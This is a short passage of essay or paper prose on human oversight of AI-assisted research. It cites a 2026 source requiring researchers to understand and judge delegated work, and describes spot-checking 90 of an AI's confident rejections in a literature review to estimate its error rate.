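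Setting the frame is not enough for oversight, even according to people who favour human control. Heidari and Mohseni require humans to understand the research as well as direct it. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) lets a lead researcher delegate the operational work after setting the problem, its constraints and the criteria for judging results, but the researcher must still assess the approach, examine the evidence and make the final decision about what to claim.

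The literature review was close to a best case, because the criteria were clear, the task was well within the AI's ability, and a person could check any decision in a minute or two. Even so, the researchers could not tell from the written criteria alone whether the AI was applying them. They had to check 90 of its confident rejections to conclude that fewer than about 4% of all such rejections were likely to be mistakes.
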